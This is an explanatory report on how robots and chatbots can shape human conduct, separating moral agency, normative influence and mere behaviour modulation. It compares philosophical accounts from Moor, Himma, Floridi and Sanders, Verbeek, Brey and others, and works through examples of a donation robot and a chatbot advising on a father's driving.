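# Moral Agency, Normative Influence and Behaviour Modulation in Artificial Systems

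## What the three terms mean

People attribute moral agency, normative influence and behaviour modulation to artificial systems such as robots and chatbots. A moral agent can act on moral reasons and answer for what it does. A system exerts normative influence when it affects people through their beliefs about what is right, expected or approved. It modulates behaviour when it changes what people do, by any means. Roboticists, psychologists and philosophers study all three, sometimes in the same paper, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for evidence of another.

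Take a free museum that lives on gifts. By the exit stands a donation box, and beside the box a robot.

Suppose the robot merely stands there. It has no voice and never moves, yet on days when the staff put it out they find more money in the box. Perhaps visitors stop to look at the robot and so notice the box. This is *behaviour modulation*: any change a system causes in what people do. Where the change does not work through norms, as here, it is "mere" modulation. (Give the robot eyes and the case gets harder, because a visitor who feels watched may begin to think about what others would approve of.)

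*Normative influence* is an effect on human judgement or choice that works through what people take to be right, expected or approved. If the robot could speak, it might tell people at the exit that visitors ought to give and that most of them do. Some who had thought the donation box was furniture would then leave believing that other visitors expect them to give. Even if none of them had any money left, the robot would still have influenced their judgement.

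A robot would have to be capable of much more to be a *moral agent*. In the demanding sense used here, a moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and that others can fairly hold answerable. Suppose such a robot sees a man counting out his bus fare. It knows that the museum needs the money, but it understands that a request might shame him and keeps quiet for that reason. If it pressed him anyway, people could fairly blame the robot itself, and not only the museum or the manufacturer. Some philosophers require less of a moral agent, and this report labels their weaker accounts where it uses them. A moral agent also differs from a moral patient, which is a being that others can wrong, such as a baby, even if nobody would blame it for anything.

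The museum would need different evidence for each claim. To learn about the silent robot, it can put the robot out on randomly chosen days and compare the takings with those on other days. Takings alone can't show whether the talking robot changed anyone's idea of what others expect, so the museum would also have to ask visitors, including some who never met the robot. Neither kind of evidence can establish that a robot is a moral agent, which depends on what the robot can do and whether blaming it would be fair. If visitors call it one, that is evidence of *perceived moral agency*, the degree to which people rate or treat a machine as a moral agent. *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) uses the phrase because people tend to see social robots as moral agents whether or not they are.

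### How the claims come apart

A junior accountant finds that her firm is cheating its pensioners. She objects in every meeting and then resigns, but nobody changes their mind or their conduct. She is as much a moral agent as anyone, even though she has had no influence.

A speed bump makes drivers slow down because crossing it fast jolts the car. A driver who thinks the speed limit is absurd brakes as hard as one who feels a duty to nearby children to obey it. The bump therefore modulates behaviour without changing what anyone believes about speeding.

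Normative influence does not have to come from an agent either. Posters along the Italian coast ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals speak of "our" environment. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses this example in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book on social norms, to illustrate how wording might cue a norm in one culture and not in another. She gives no figures on whether the posters work. If they do, they work through what sailors think they owe to the sea or to each other, even though a poster is not a moral agent and only the people who wrote it are.

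A chatbot can also change a person's moral opinion without changing their behaviour. Someone might argue with it about meat for an evening, become convinced that eating meat is wrong, and still have a burger the next day. This is plausible, since *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) points to many studies that looked for a correlation between people's personal beliefs about what is right and their behaviour, and found none. Even beliefs about honesty, which people usually acquire in childhood, tend not to predict honest conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites LaPiere's famous 1934 report, in which he witnessed tolerant behaviour in the United States although anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread. The entry calls the evidence as a whole mixed, and adds that the older studies did not carefully separate what a person thinks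 is right from what that person believes others think is right.

Normative influence often causes behaviour modulation. A visitor who learns from the talking robot that others expect a gift may well give one, in which case the robot has done both. But each can occur without the other, as the burger and speed bump examples show. A rise in gifts alone does not establish normative influence, because the robot's voice may only have made people look up and see the box.

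### What a norm belief is

A *norm belief* is a belief about what people ought to do, what others do, or what others approve of. The talking robot could influence any of these by telling visitors that giving is right, that most visitors give, or that other visitors think they should give. These messages may have quite different effects, and Bicchieri's account of norms explains why.

She begins by arguing that a norm is more than a regular pattern of behaviour. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a collective habit but not a norm, because people do it whatever they expect others to do. Nor does a norm have to show up in behaviour. The anthropologist Turnbull reported that the Ik, a people of starving hunter-gatherers, mended their roofs at night and hunted alone so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay or catch them carrying game they would have to share. Hardly anyone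 could be seen following the norm of reciprocity, yet their conduct makes no sense without it. Beliefs alone cannot define a norm either, since the Ik had the beliefs but arranged their lives so that they never had to act on them.

Her own definition combines a rule, a preference and two kinds of expectation. Let *R* be a rule of behaviour, *P* a population, and *S* a type of situation in which people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a sufficiently large part of *P* consists of people each of whom

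- knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of type *S*, and
- prefers to conform to *R* in such situations, on condition that he or she
  - believes that enough others conform to it (*empirical expectations*), and
  - believes that enough others expect him or her to conform, and perhaps also that they may punish or reward (*normative expectations*).

The population follows the norm if the condition holds for enough of these people. Otherwise, the norm still exists but the population does not follow it. Bicchieri gives no number for "enough". Each person has a threshold, and what matters is whether that person believes others have reached it.

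The museum fits the definition well, because every visitor would like it to stay open but would rather someone else paid. Suppose a visitor is willing to give if most people give and think she should, but she believes most people walk past the donation box, so she does too. If the robot convinces her that most visitors give and expect her to do the same, she may donate, even though she is no more generous than before.

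Bicchieri also states the point in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect, and each would do better by defecting whatever the other does. A norm of cooperation changes how a player ranks the outcomes:

| Outcome for the player | Rank without the norm | Rank with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Second | Best |
| Player defects, other cooperates | Best | Third |
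| Both defect | Third | Second |
| Player cooperates, other defects | Worst | Worst |

Without the norm, the only equilibrium (an outcome from which neither player can gain by switching alone) is mutual defection. With the norm, there are two equilibria, one in which both players follow it and one in which neither does. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. A machine that altered only those expectations could therefore move a group from one equilibrium to the other.

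Expectations can also sustain a norm that hardly anyone believes in. Bicchieri's example is a community where most women dislike the veil and do not think they ought to wear it, but each believes the others expect it of her. All of them wear it, and each may assume the others do so out of conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A system that showed these women what the others privately think could change a great deal of behaviour without changing anybody's view of the veil.

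A person's own view of what is right seems to predict their behaviour less well than their other beliefs about norms. Bicchieri finds that behaviour correlates more reliably with what people believe their group thinks they ought to do. A researcher who asks museum visitors only whether giving is right has therefore probably measured the belief least likely to predict whether they put money in the donation box. Much less is known about whether people are influenced more by what they believe others think they ought to do or by what they believe others actually do. *Do the Right Thing* took up this question because the two beliefs can conflict, as they do where everyone condemns bribery but pays bribes. The study used the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum with another.

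All this concerns social norms. Bicchieri argues that people follow social norms conditionally and moral norms unconditionally. "Nobody else pays" is a tolerable excuse for not paying one's dues, but no one would accept "the other soldiers did it" as an excuse for killing prisoners. She grants that the line between the two is debatable. But if she is roughly right, learning what other people do should change behaviour much more readily under a social norm than under a moral one.

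A norm can also affect conduct without any norm belief changing. On Bicchieri's view, people mostly follow norms automatically, as default rules triggered by cues in the situation. A robot that says "please remember the box" to people who already think they should give makes that norm more salient, which is called *norm activation*. *Norm change* means altering the norm belief itself. Both are normative influence, and researchers can distinguish them only by measuring the beliefs, either before and after the influence or against a comparison group.

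Bicchieri offers her definition as a rational reconstruction, meaning a precise substitute for a vague everyday concept. Such a substitute is justified only if it yields testable predictions. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines norms more loosely, as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. These rules are typically visible in common behaviour that social pressure maintains. The working definition of normative influence is compatible with either account, though the practice of asking which belief changed comes from Bicchieri.

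### Two uses of "normative influence"

Social psychologists have long used "normative social influence" in a narrower sense. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, defined it as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", meaning expectations whose fulfilment brings good feeling and solidarity. They contrasted it with informational influence, in which a person accepts what another says "as evidence about reality". The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. People sometimes go along with what a group says without believing it, and sometimes believe an opponent they have no wish to please.

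Deutsch and Gerard's experiment shows how little normative influence has to do with morality. Students at New York University had the easy task of matching the length of a line to one of three others. On 12 of every 18 trials, they were given unanimous wrong answers from the other participants. In one part of the study, the students sat behind partitions and saw the supposed answers of three others as lights on a panel. The experimenters told some of them that they formed a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Over two series of trials, these students went along with the false answers 12.47 times on average, compared with 5.92 times for students who had heard nothing about a group. Seven of the 15 group members spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the others, while none of the 13 students in the comparison condition did. Deutsch and Gerard attributed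 the difference to normative influence, since the lights carried the same information in both conditions. That is plausible but not certain, because the prize rewarded accuracy and so also gave unsure students more reason to rely on other people's judgement.

Textbooks still teach the distinction between normative and informational influence. BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming* defines normative influence as conforming to be liked and avoid rejection, and attributes real and lasting changes of belief to informational influence instead.

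Robotics researchers usually use "normative influence" in nearly the opposite sense. Jackson and Williams use it for a robot's part in shaping, creating and enforcing a community's norms, which means changing what people believe. In their view, even a driverless car might have some of this influence if human drivers began to copy the distance it keeps from the car in front. They call such influence passive and incidental, and think that robots with language can exert theirs actively and on purpose. Some of their evidence fits this sense of the term well. In their experiments, people rated a harmful act as more permissible after reading or watching a dialogue in which a robot asked a clarifying question about a command to do it. But they also cite robots' power to persuade and to create pressure to conform, and people can yield to such pressure without changing their beliefs about norms. They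 also call robots' influence uniquely powerful, while conceding that they collected no data on the effect of a human behaving the same way.

To keep the two meanings apart, this report calls what Deutsch and Gerard described *approval-driven conformity*, which means going along with others to gain approval or avoid disapproval. It is one form of normative influence in the working sense, because it depends on what people think others approve of. *Informational influence* means going along with others because their answer is taken as evidence of the truth. It counts as normative influence in the working sense when the question is what is right or what other people expect, but not when the question is the length of a line. For example, a visitor who believes the robot's report that most people give has accepted information about a norm. The classification does not depend on whether the robot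 intended the effect or could intend anything.

Research on this subject has no fixed vocabulary. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response* (2022) distinguishes compliance with a robot's requests from "moral influence" over people's systems of norms. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) treats influence over norms as a possible long-term result of robots' "persuasive power", a term that also includes coercion. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) raises the concern that robots may "weaken" norms among the people they talk to. This report uses the definitions in this section throughout, whatever words a study uses for what it measured.

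## What makes something a moral agent

Philosophers disagree about what a machine would need to be a moral agent. Some think it would need consciousness or real beliefs and desires, while others think good behaviour would be enough. The easiest way to compare these accounts is to apply them to the same case.

Suppose Marta's father has early dementia and still drives. She asks a chatbot whether she should report him to the licensing authority. It urges her to talk to him first, and to report him if he won't give up the keys, because he could kill someone. He refuses, so she reports him and he loses his licence. The chatbot has exerted normative influence, because Marta had thought a daughter must not go behind her father's back and it persuaded her that she should in this case. It has also changed what she did. Accounts of moral agency differ on whether the chatbot is also a moral agent,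 and on whether its effects on Marta are relevant to that question.

### Moor's four kinds

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes at least four kinds of ethical agent, and he includes software as well as machines with bodies.

- An *ethical impact agent* is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
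- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples include cash machines that check for funds before paying out, and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when the ground is near.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethical information in many kinds of situation, judge what to do, and find a reasonable way through when principles conflict. Moor thinks of it as acting *from* ethics and not merely in line with ethics.
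- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Marta's chatbot is an ethical impact agent, because her father lost his licence and the local cyclists are safer. If its developers trained it to refuse requests for forged medical letters, it is also an implicit ethical agent. Whether it is an explicit one depends on how it arrived at its reply. There would be a good case for calling it one if it weighed her father's dignity against the risk to strangers, and would have answered differently about a man who only drove a tractor round his own field. Nothing in the exchange suggests that it is a full ethical agent, and Moor thought robots were unlikely to become full agents in the foreseeable future.

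A machine is an agent of the first kind if it affects people, so the category tells us little about moral agency. Moor imagines a program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It does good before 2000 and harm afterwards, so it turns from an ethical agent into an unethical one at midnight without anybody changing the code. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) makes a similar point with two toasters. One burns your hand and the other has a light to warn you that it is hot, but neither is a moral agent in any substantive sense. Explicit agents are defined by how they reach their judgements. The chatbot would still have been an explicit agent if Marta had closed the laptop and ignored an excellent piece of moral reasoning.

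Moor wanted robot ethics to aim at explicit agents. A natural objection is that nothing can do ethics without being aware of what it is doing. He replied that a chess computer isn't conscious either, yet it plays well because it receives the right information and processes it well. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because checkmate settles a chess game, while sensible people could argue for years about whether Marta did the right thing. Moor knew that people disagree about ethics, so he preferred to judge a robot by the justifications it could give. He would accept that it was competent in an area if these were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. That was a reasonable test in 2009, but a chatbot trained on an enormous amount of human writing can probably produce a persuasive case for reporting Marta's father and, if she asks again, another for leaving him alone. Formosa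 and colleagues worry that such apparent deliberation may only be sophisticated pattern matching. A better test is reasons-responsiveness, which means that the verdict changes when the morally relevant facts change and stays the same when only irrelevant ones do.

Moor also separates competence from permission. A robot might be fully competent to choose a woman's dinner, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. Similarly, a chatbot might be better than Marta at weighing up her father's case and still not be entitled to decide it.

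### Accounts that require a mind

Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009) counts people and dogs as agents because they perform acts, but not trees, because a tree doesn't grow leaves on purpose. A *moral* agent is an agent accountable for its behaviour under moral standards. Himma says that moral agency is generally thought to require two capacities, which together are enough.

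One requirement for moral agency is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which means at least being their direct cause. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down further. A moral agent needs moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and a grasp of basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also recognize the facts that make a rule apply, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head, and apply the rules correctly in clear cases.

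Judged only by its output, Marta's chatbot does well on the second capacity. It uses the concepts, and it treated the dementia as a reason to worry about other road users. But Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that both capacities, as well as accountability, presuppose consciousness. He argues that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. Marta could type "you have broken up my family", and the chatbot could produce an apology, but if it feels nothing, her reproach is pointless on Himma's view. He does not permanently rule out machines as moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) note in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* that he thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and enough like a human being.

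On this account, whether something is a moral agent does not depend on its effects on people. Himma describes a man whom someone has injected with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. If the man then breaks a stranger's jaw, he is not accountable for it, because he did not choose freely.

The philosopher Jen Semler challenges the consciousness requirement. MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, a summary of her paper, lists four capacities that she considers central to moral agency: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that a being could have all four without being conscious. If she is right, deliberation is a poor argument for Himma's requirement. He could still appeal to accountability, which is not among the four. A being might understand that it had done wrong, and blaming it might still be pointless because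 it could not mind. The disagreement is therefore partly about the purpose of blame. Himma's position is stronger if blame is meant to make the wrongdoer feel something, but consciousness may not be needed if the aim is to get the wrongdoer to see a reason and act on it next time.

Deborah Johnson, another philosopher, argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. As Behdadi and Munthe set out her view, something is a moral agent when

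1. it causes a physical event with its body,
2. it has an internal state, made up of its own desires, beliefs and other intentional states, that amounts to a reason for acting,
3. this state directly causes the event, and
4. the event has some effect of moral importance.

The chatbot meets the first condition if a data centre and Marta's screen count as a body, and it easily meets the fourth. But in Johnson's view computers have no mental states of their own, so it fails the second condition and therefore the third. On this view, it did not believe that the old man was dangerous or want the cyclists to live. Any purpose it has came from its designers, whose intentions Johnson finds in the way an artefact functions. It can therefore be a moral entity, unlike a stone in the road, without being a moral agent.

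Her fourth condition mentions effects, but Behdadi and Munthe leave it aside because it only determines whether an agent exercised its moral agency on a given occasion.

Johnson has a further argument, which is that computers will always be the products of human decisions, however independently they come to behave. Critics reply that children are products too. Their parents supply the DNA and most of the early instruction, so if being made by others disqualifies a machine, it seems to disqualify everyone. Johnson could answer that human behaviour is not fully determined, since she holds that accountability only makes sense because of this somewhat mysterious feature of people. Behdadi and Munthe respond that this exposes human moral agency to all the usual objections about free will, and that engineers might build the same feature into a machine. (Chatbots already choose their words partly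 at random, and nobody thinks better of their morals for it.)

The argument from design therefore looks weak, but Johnson's requirement that moral agents have beliefs and desires does not depend on it. Whether an artificial system can meet that requirement depends on what it takes to have a belief. Behdadi and Munthe point out that the capacities involved in practical rationality can be understood as dispositions to respond suitably to circumstances, and that a stock-trading system may have them within its narrow field. On that reading, the chatbot might have some of these capacities too. If beliefs require consciousness, Johnson's account raises the same questions as Himma's.

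### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) conclude in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call their subject "mind-less morality". Their notion of moral agency is deliberately much weaker than the demanding one, which requires a mind.

Their account depends on the idea of a *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features that someone chooses to observe when describing a thing. A buyer may describe a used car by its price, mileage and colour, while a mechanic describes the same car by the wear on its brakes. Neither description is wrong, but some questions have an answer only at one of the levels. Floridi and Sanders hold that "is it an agent?" always has to be asked at a level too, and they give three guidelines:

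- *interactivity*: the thing responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- *autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- *adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

At Marta's level, the observable features are the messages between her and the chatbot. It answers her, so it is interactive. Its early replies are full of soothing phrases. After she tells it to stop, it answers the same sort of question bluntly, so as far as she can see its rules have changed. Autonomy is harder to show, because an ordinary chatbot does nothing until somebody writes to it. But if the company has set it up to follow up unprompted, and on Thursday it asks how the talk with her father went, then at her level it has acted without a stimulus.

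An engineer uses a different level of abstraction, at which the observable features include a timer, a set of fixed parameters and the transcript of the whole conversation. One unchanging rule turns the transcript into the next reply. Marta's request for bluntness was part of that transcript, so the chatbot does not adapt at this level, although it did at the other.

Formosa and colleagues apply the same three criteria to current AI systems and conclude that they fail. In their view, a large language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots, responds mechanically to prompts and cannot learn from experience while running, whereas a bacterium continually adjusts its course to survive. Their description of the model is close to the engineer's. They also read the criteria as requiring the system to have its own goals, which is more than Floridi and Sanders ask for. Under the 2004 account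 as it stands, a chatbot's agency depends on who is observing it, and it is fair to question whether a status that changes with the observer is worth having. Floridi and Sanders would say that every description, including a description of a person, has some level of abstraction, and that it is better to state it.

To be a *moral* agent, something must also be able to do good or evil. Floridi and Sanders suggest thinking of morality as a threshold on the observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The idea works best when the features are numerical. For example, one might count the dangerous medical instructions a chatbot gives and set the threshold at zero. The account also counts animals and organisations as moral agents, and Floridi and Sanders accept that its main drawback is that it includes artificial agents.

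This account comes closest to making effects on people part of moral agency, because its definition includes being a possible source of good or bad and requires nothing about the machine's inner life. Floridi and Sanders had argued earlier, in *Artificial Evil*, that autonomous agents in cyberspace bring about a kind of evil that fits neither of the two traditional categories, which are the products of human agency, such as war and torture, and natural disasters. If the chatbot had talked Marta into letting her father drive, and he had then hit a cyclist, they could call the chatbot a source of evil in its own right.

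Even so, the ability to persuade is not enough to make something a moral agent. A leaflet from the licensing authority might have persuaded Marta just as well, but it cannot respond to her or change its own rules at any level of abstraction she is likely to choose. Brey (2014) uses the more modest term "moral factors" for the parts of a network that have moral implications. Persuasion is also neither good nor bad in itself. A chatbot that can only persuade people to paint their hallways green influences them without approaching a moral threshold. Nor is persuasion necessary, because a program that wiped a hospital's records without communicating with anyone could count as a moral agent for Floridi and Sanders. They require the capacity to do good or harm by any route, along with the three criteria. Evidence that a chatbot changed people's moral opinions therefore shows, at most, one way in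 which it might meet one of the conditions.

Many philosophers object that an action without an intention behind it isn't a moral action. Floridi and Sanders answer that this objection presupposes privileged access to the agent's mental states, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Since we judge that other people are moral agents from what we can observe, they propose to define moral agency by observable features. This argument doesn't establish their definition, because having to rely on outward signs doesn't show that moral agency is nothing more than those signs. Behdadi and Munthe describe an alternative, due to the philosopher Johansson, in which we treat whatever behaves like a conscious agent *as if* it were one, without redefining moral agency.

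Separating moral agency from responsibility causes more trouble. Floridi and Sanders say that we do not blame artificial agents, even when we rightly regard them as sources of evil. But if the manufacturer could not have predicted what the machine would do, it may seem unfair to blame the manufacturer either, and then nobody answers for what happened to the cyclist. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Floridi and Sanders can reply that people may still censure, modify or reprogram the machine. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses their own levels of abstraction to bring out differences between computers and people, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility. The paper concludes, in a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, that it does not, because the limits set by the designer do so much to steer what the program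 becomes. This narrows the gap, but only by putting the blame back on a human being. Calling the machine a moral agent still helps to identify dangerous systems, but the machine lacks the answerability that the demanding account requires.

### Accounts that begin with practice

Behdadi and Munthe think this debate has gone wrong because its participants use many different concepts of moral agency, often without explaining them, and so may not be disagreeing at all. Meanwhile, hospitals and armies have to decide what to do with their machines. Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far we should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as giving people responsibility and holding them to account, instead of asking what moral agency requires.

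For Marta's chatbot, this means asking whether it should advise on family conflicts at all, who is accountable for bad advice, and whether treating the chatbot as sharing the responsibility would help anyone. Effects on people now matter a great deal. Behdadi and Munthe say that the value of a machine's task, its possible harm to others and its wider social consequences should all help decide how we treat it. But these are reasons to include the machine in a practice or keep it out, not evidence that it has a property called moral agency.

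The old question probably can't be dropped so easily, because whether it is fair to hold a chatbot accountable seems to depend on whether it can understand what it is accused of. That is roughly what Himma and Johnson were asking. Behdadi and Munthe allow for this. They would still weigh consciousness, rationality and other such properties for each practice, without needing the term "moral agent". They also raise a difficulty they call the demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans who belong in our practices, and loosening it to include all those humans may let in machines that don't belong. They offer no solution and say they don't know how serious the problem is.

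Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, also starts from practice, but uses it to answer the old question. She follows P. F. Strawson, who held that to be a responsible agent is to be a fitting target of responses such as resentment and gratitude, and asks what these responses track. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at the sports bar to see the end of the match, and his friend resents him for it. If he turns up next time, he may have come because he promised or because he wants to avoid the pain of being resented again, and his friend can hardly tell which. Gogoshin concludes that our practices reward and punish behaviour, and neither detect nor reliably produce respect for moral reasons. If responsible agency is whatever these practices track, then it is the capacity to behave reliably in accordance with moral norms, and a robot with that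 capacity would be a responsible agent.

Gogoshin calls this behavioural moral agency and ranks it well below moral autonomy, the ability to act for moral reasons, which she does not expect of robots. One sound reply to Marta would not be enough to qualify, because the chatbot would have to conform dependably to the norms of an adviser's role, which presumably include not lying to people or bullying them. Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to find out whether machines can do this. Her account does not require a moral agent to influence anyone either, since an adviser whom everyone ignores can still follow every norm of the role.

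A machine that cannot feel guilt is not a suitable target for blame. Gogoshin discusses this "blame vacuum" at length, along with the risk that people will use robots as scapegoats. She answers that an agent can be responsible without being a suitable target for active blame, and that we already live with people who don't respond to blame in a satisfying way, including some who are struggling with addiction or mental disorder. She proposes institutions that would make amends to victims when the wrongdoer, whether such a person or a robot, can't. She admits that without a public consensus on what robots are for, the vacuum could still do serious damage. Another consequence of her view is harder to accept. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, however we may treat them, which means that a lifelong swindler would not be a responsible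 agent even though a dependable chatbot would be.

A third account, published in July 2026, starts from practice and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that moral agency is a standing within a human practice, not a capacity. He borrows the philosopher Robert Brandom's picture of conversation as scorekeeping, in which people who assert something commit themselves to it, others may challenge them, and those who cannot defend the claim lose their entitlement to it. Marta might tell her brother, on the basis of a chatbot's reply, that the law obliged her to report their father. If he asks how she knows, she has to find the statute or withdraw the claim, whereas the chatbot has made no commitment and has no entitlement to lose.

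Fenoglio says that in such exchanges only the human receiver enforces correctness, only humans bear accountability, and what an output counts for in practice depends entirely on what people do with it. His account therefore separates influence from agency most firmly. The advice became a reason for Marta when she accepted it as one, so its power over her depends on her acceptance. Greater capability would not give the chatbot standing. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which language models show a limited and unreliable ability to report on their own internal states, and he denies that any such finding could establish standing, because he holds that no behaviour can establish it.

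If people confer this standing, it seems they could confer it on a chatbot by treating it as accountable, and users do challenge chatbots and get retractions. Fenoglio answers that standing requires reciprocal assessment. A participant must be open to sanction and must bear the consequences when others withdraw its entitlements. A chatbot loses nothing by retracting a claim, so it does not meet that requirement. Perceived moral agency, however widespread, would therefore not be enough for him. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the right kind of position. If they could, the evidence would have to come from how those institutions worked, not from how clever the systems were or how many people they had persuaded.

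## How a thing can shape conduct without being a moral agent

Marta's chatbot may not be a moral agent, but her father lost his licence after she took its advice. Philosophers of technology have long studied the moral effects of much simpler objects, such as speed bumps and turnstiles. They have tried to explain how an object can matter morally even if blaming it would be silly.

### Technological mediation

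In the early 1990s Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour introduced the idea of a *script*, meaning the user behaviour that designers build into an object. A car that won't start until the driver has fastened the seat belt has a script, and so does a coffee cup too flimsy to wash. *Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) made scripts part of a wider theory of *technological mediation*, which holds that the things people use help shape what people do and how the world appears to them.

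According to Verbeek, objects invite some actions and inhibit others. A family that buys a microwave to save time may end up eating instant meals separately. Objects also amplify some aspects of the world and reduce others. An infrared camera hides most of what the naked eye sees in a tree, but it shows whether the tree is healthy. His central moral example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of the fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, so parents come to see the fetus partly in terms of health and disease. They face a decision that earlier parents did not, and declining the scan is also a decision. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) adds that moral concepts play a part in such changes. One example is "brain death", a concept whose moral implications took shape alongside new medical technologies.

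Designers cannot fully control these effects. Revolving doors were designed to keep out draughts, but they also keep out people in wheelchairs. Verbeek therefore wants designers to try to foresee how their products will influence people, and to involve users and pressure groups in the design. The philosopher Hans Achterhuis had gone further and called on people to "moralize" objects deliberately, for instance by using turnstiles to make sure that passengers have tickets. His critics replied that this would threaten freedom and democracy, and that people whom technology steers are not acting morally at all. Verbeek answers that laws restrict freedom too, and that technologies will influence people whether or not anyone plans it. That is a good defence of turnstiles, but the critics are right that a passenger who buys a ticket only because of the turnstile has not become more honest.

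In later work, Verbeek makes the more controversial claim that moral agency is "distributed over both humans and technological artefacts". Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, object that artefacts are passive. A path through an Alpine valley steers walkers without intending anything. They also accuse Verbeek of confusing the origin of people's moral beliefs with their justification. Ultrasound may well affect what parents believe about a fetus, but so may the Pope, and nobody concludes that the parents and the Pope don't exist separately. In their view, artefacts are never moral agents or responsible, though they can affect whether an action is right. For example, pressing a button on a suitcase is wrong if there is a bomb inside, but may be harmless if there isn't.

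Verbeek replied to his critics in *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology* (2014), a chapter of *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, which he edited with Peter Kroes. He argues that neither things nor people have moral agency by themselves, and that agency arises from the relations between them. He also points out that nobody developed ultrasound to change decisions about abortion, so its influence cannot be reduced to its designers' intentions.

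This reply does not help much on the demanding account of moral agency, which requires someone who can answer for what happened. If a decision about a pregnancy turns out badly, we can ask the parents, and perhaps the doctor, for their reasons, but we can't ask a combination of parents and scanner. Verbeek's observations about ultrasound are still valuable, because they concern influence and would be just as true if the parents were the only moral agents involved.

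### Moral factors

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) tries to account for the moral role of artefacts without calling them agents. He credits theories like Verbeek's with drawing attention to this role, which philosophers had neglected, but thinks they blur the difference between actions and mere events, and between those who can deliberate about right and wrong and those who can't. We can argue with a driver who speeds past a school, and blame her, but we can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. When the bump slows her down, it was the designers and traffic controllers who intended this.

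Brey proposes a *structural ethics*, which examines whole networks of people, things and organisations and asks what contributes to a moral outcome. He calls anything that does so a *moral factor*, and he classifies moral factors in three ways:

- A factor is *positive* or *negative* relative to a particular moral principle, depending on whether it helps to uphold or violate it.
- It is *intentional* if someone meant it to contribute in that way, and otherwise *accidental*. A speed bump and a pothole may slow cars equally well, but only the bump is an intentional factor.
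- It is *behaviour-oriented* if it influences what someone does, as a seat belt warning light does, and *outcome-oriented* if it contributes to a good or bad result. A computer network that gives some users more bandwidth at random produces an unfair result even if nobody behaves any differently.

If the museum's staff put the robot by the donation box to raise more money, it is an intentional, behaviour-oriented factor. It is a positive factor relative to the principle that people should help pay for what they enjoy. If it embarrasses visitors who have no money to spare, it is also a negative factor relative to the principle that a museum shouldn't shame the poor. Brey would hold only people responsible, such as the staff and the manufacturer.

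The drawback of this approach is its breadth. Peterson and Spahn make a similar objection to Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, who think artefacts are morally relevant because they change which actions are open to people and how attractive those actions are. Peterson and Spahn point out that storms and volcanoes do this too. Brey can accept this consequence because he includes natural objects among the moral factors and doesn't claim that artefacts are special.

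More importantly for this report, Brey's categories leave out *how* a factor influences someone. A driver may fasten his seat belt because the warning light irritates him, or because it reminds him of a promise to his wife. In both cases, the light is a behaviour-oriented factor. Chatbots also fit awkwardly into Brey's contrast between people, whom we can argue with, and objects, which we can only rebuild. He suggests the term "quasi-moral agents" for advanced systems that can deliberate about morality but lack full responsibility. But whatever we call a chatbot, we still need to know whether it influences people through norms.

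### Routes from a machine to a person's conduct

Verbeek observes that a traffic sign slows drivers because of what it signifies, while a speed bump does so as a material thing. This distinction is close to the one between normative influence and mere modulation, but a "wet paint" sign also works by its meaning, and most people obey it only to protect their clothes. A better test is whether the effect would remain if the person had no beliefs about what is right, expected or approved. If it would, it is mere modulation.

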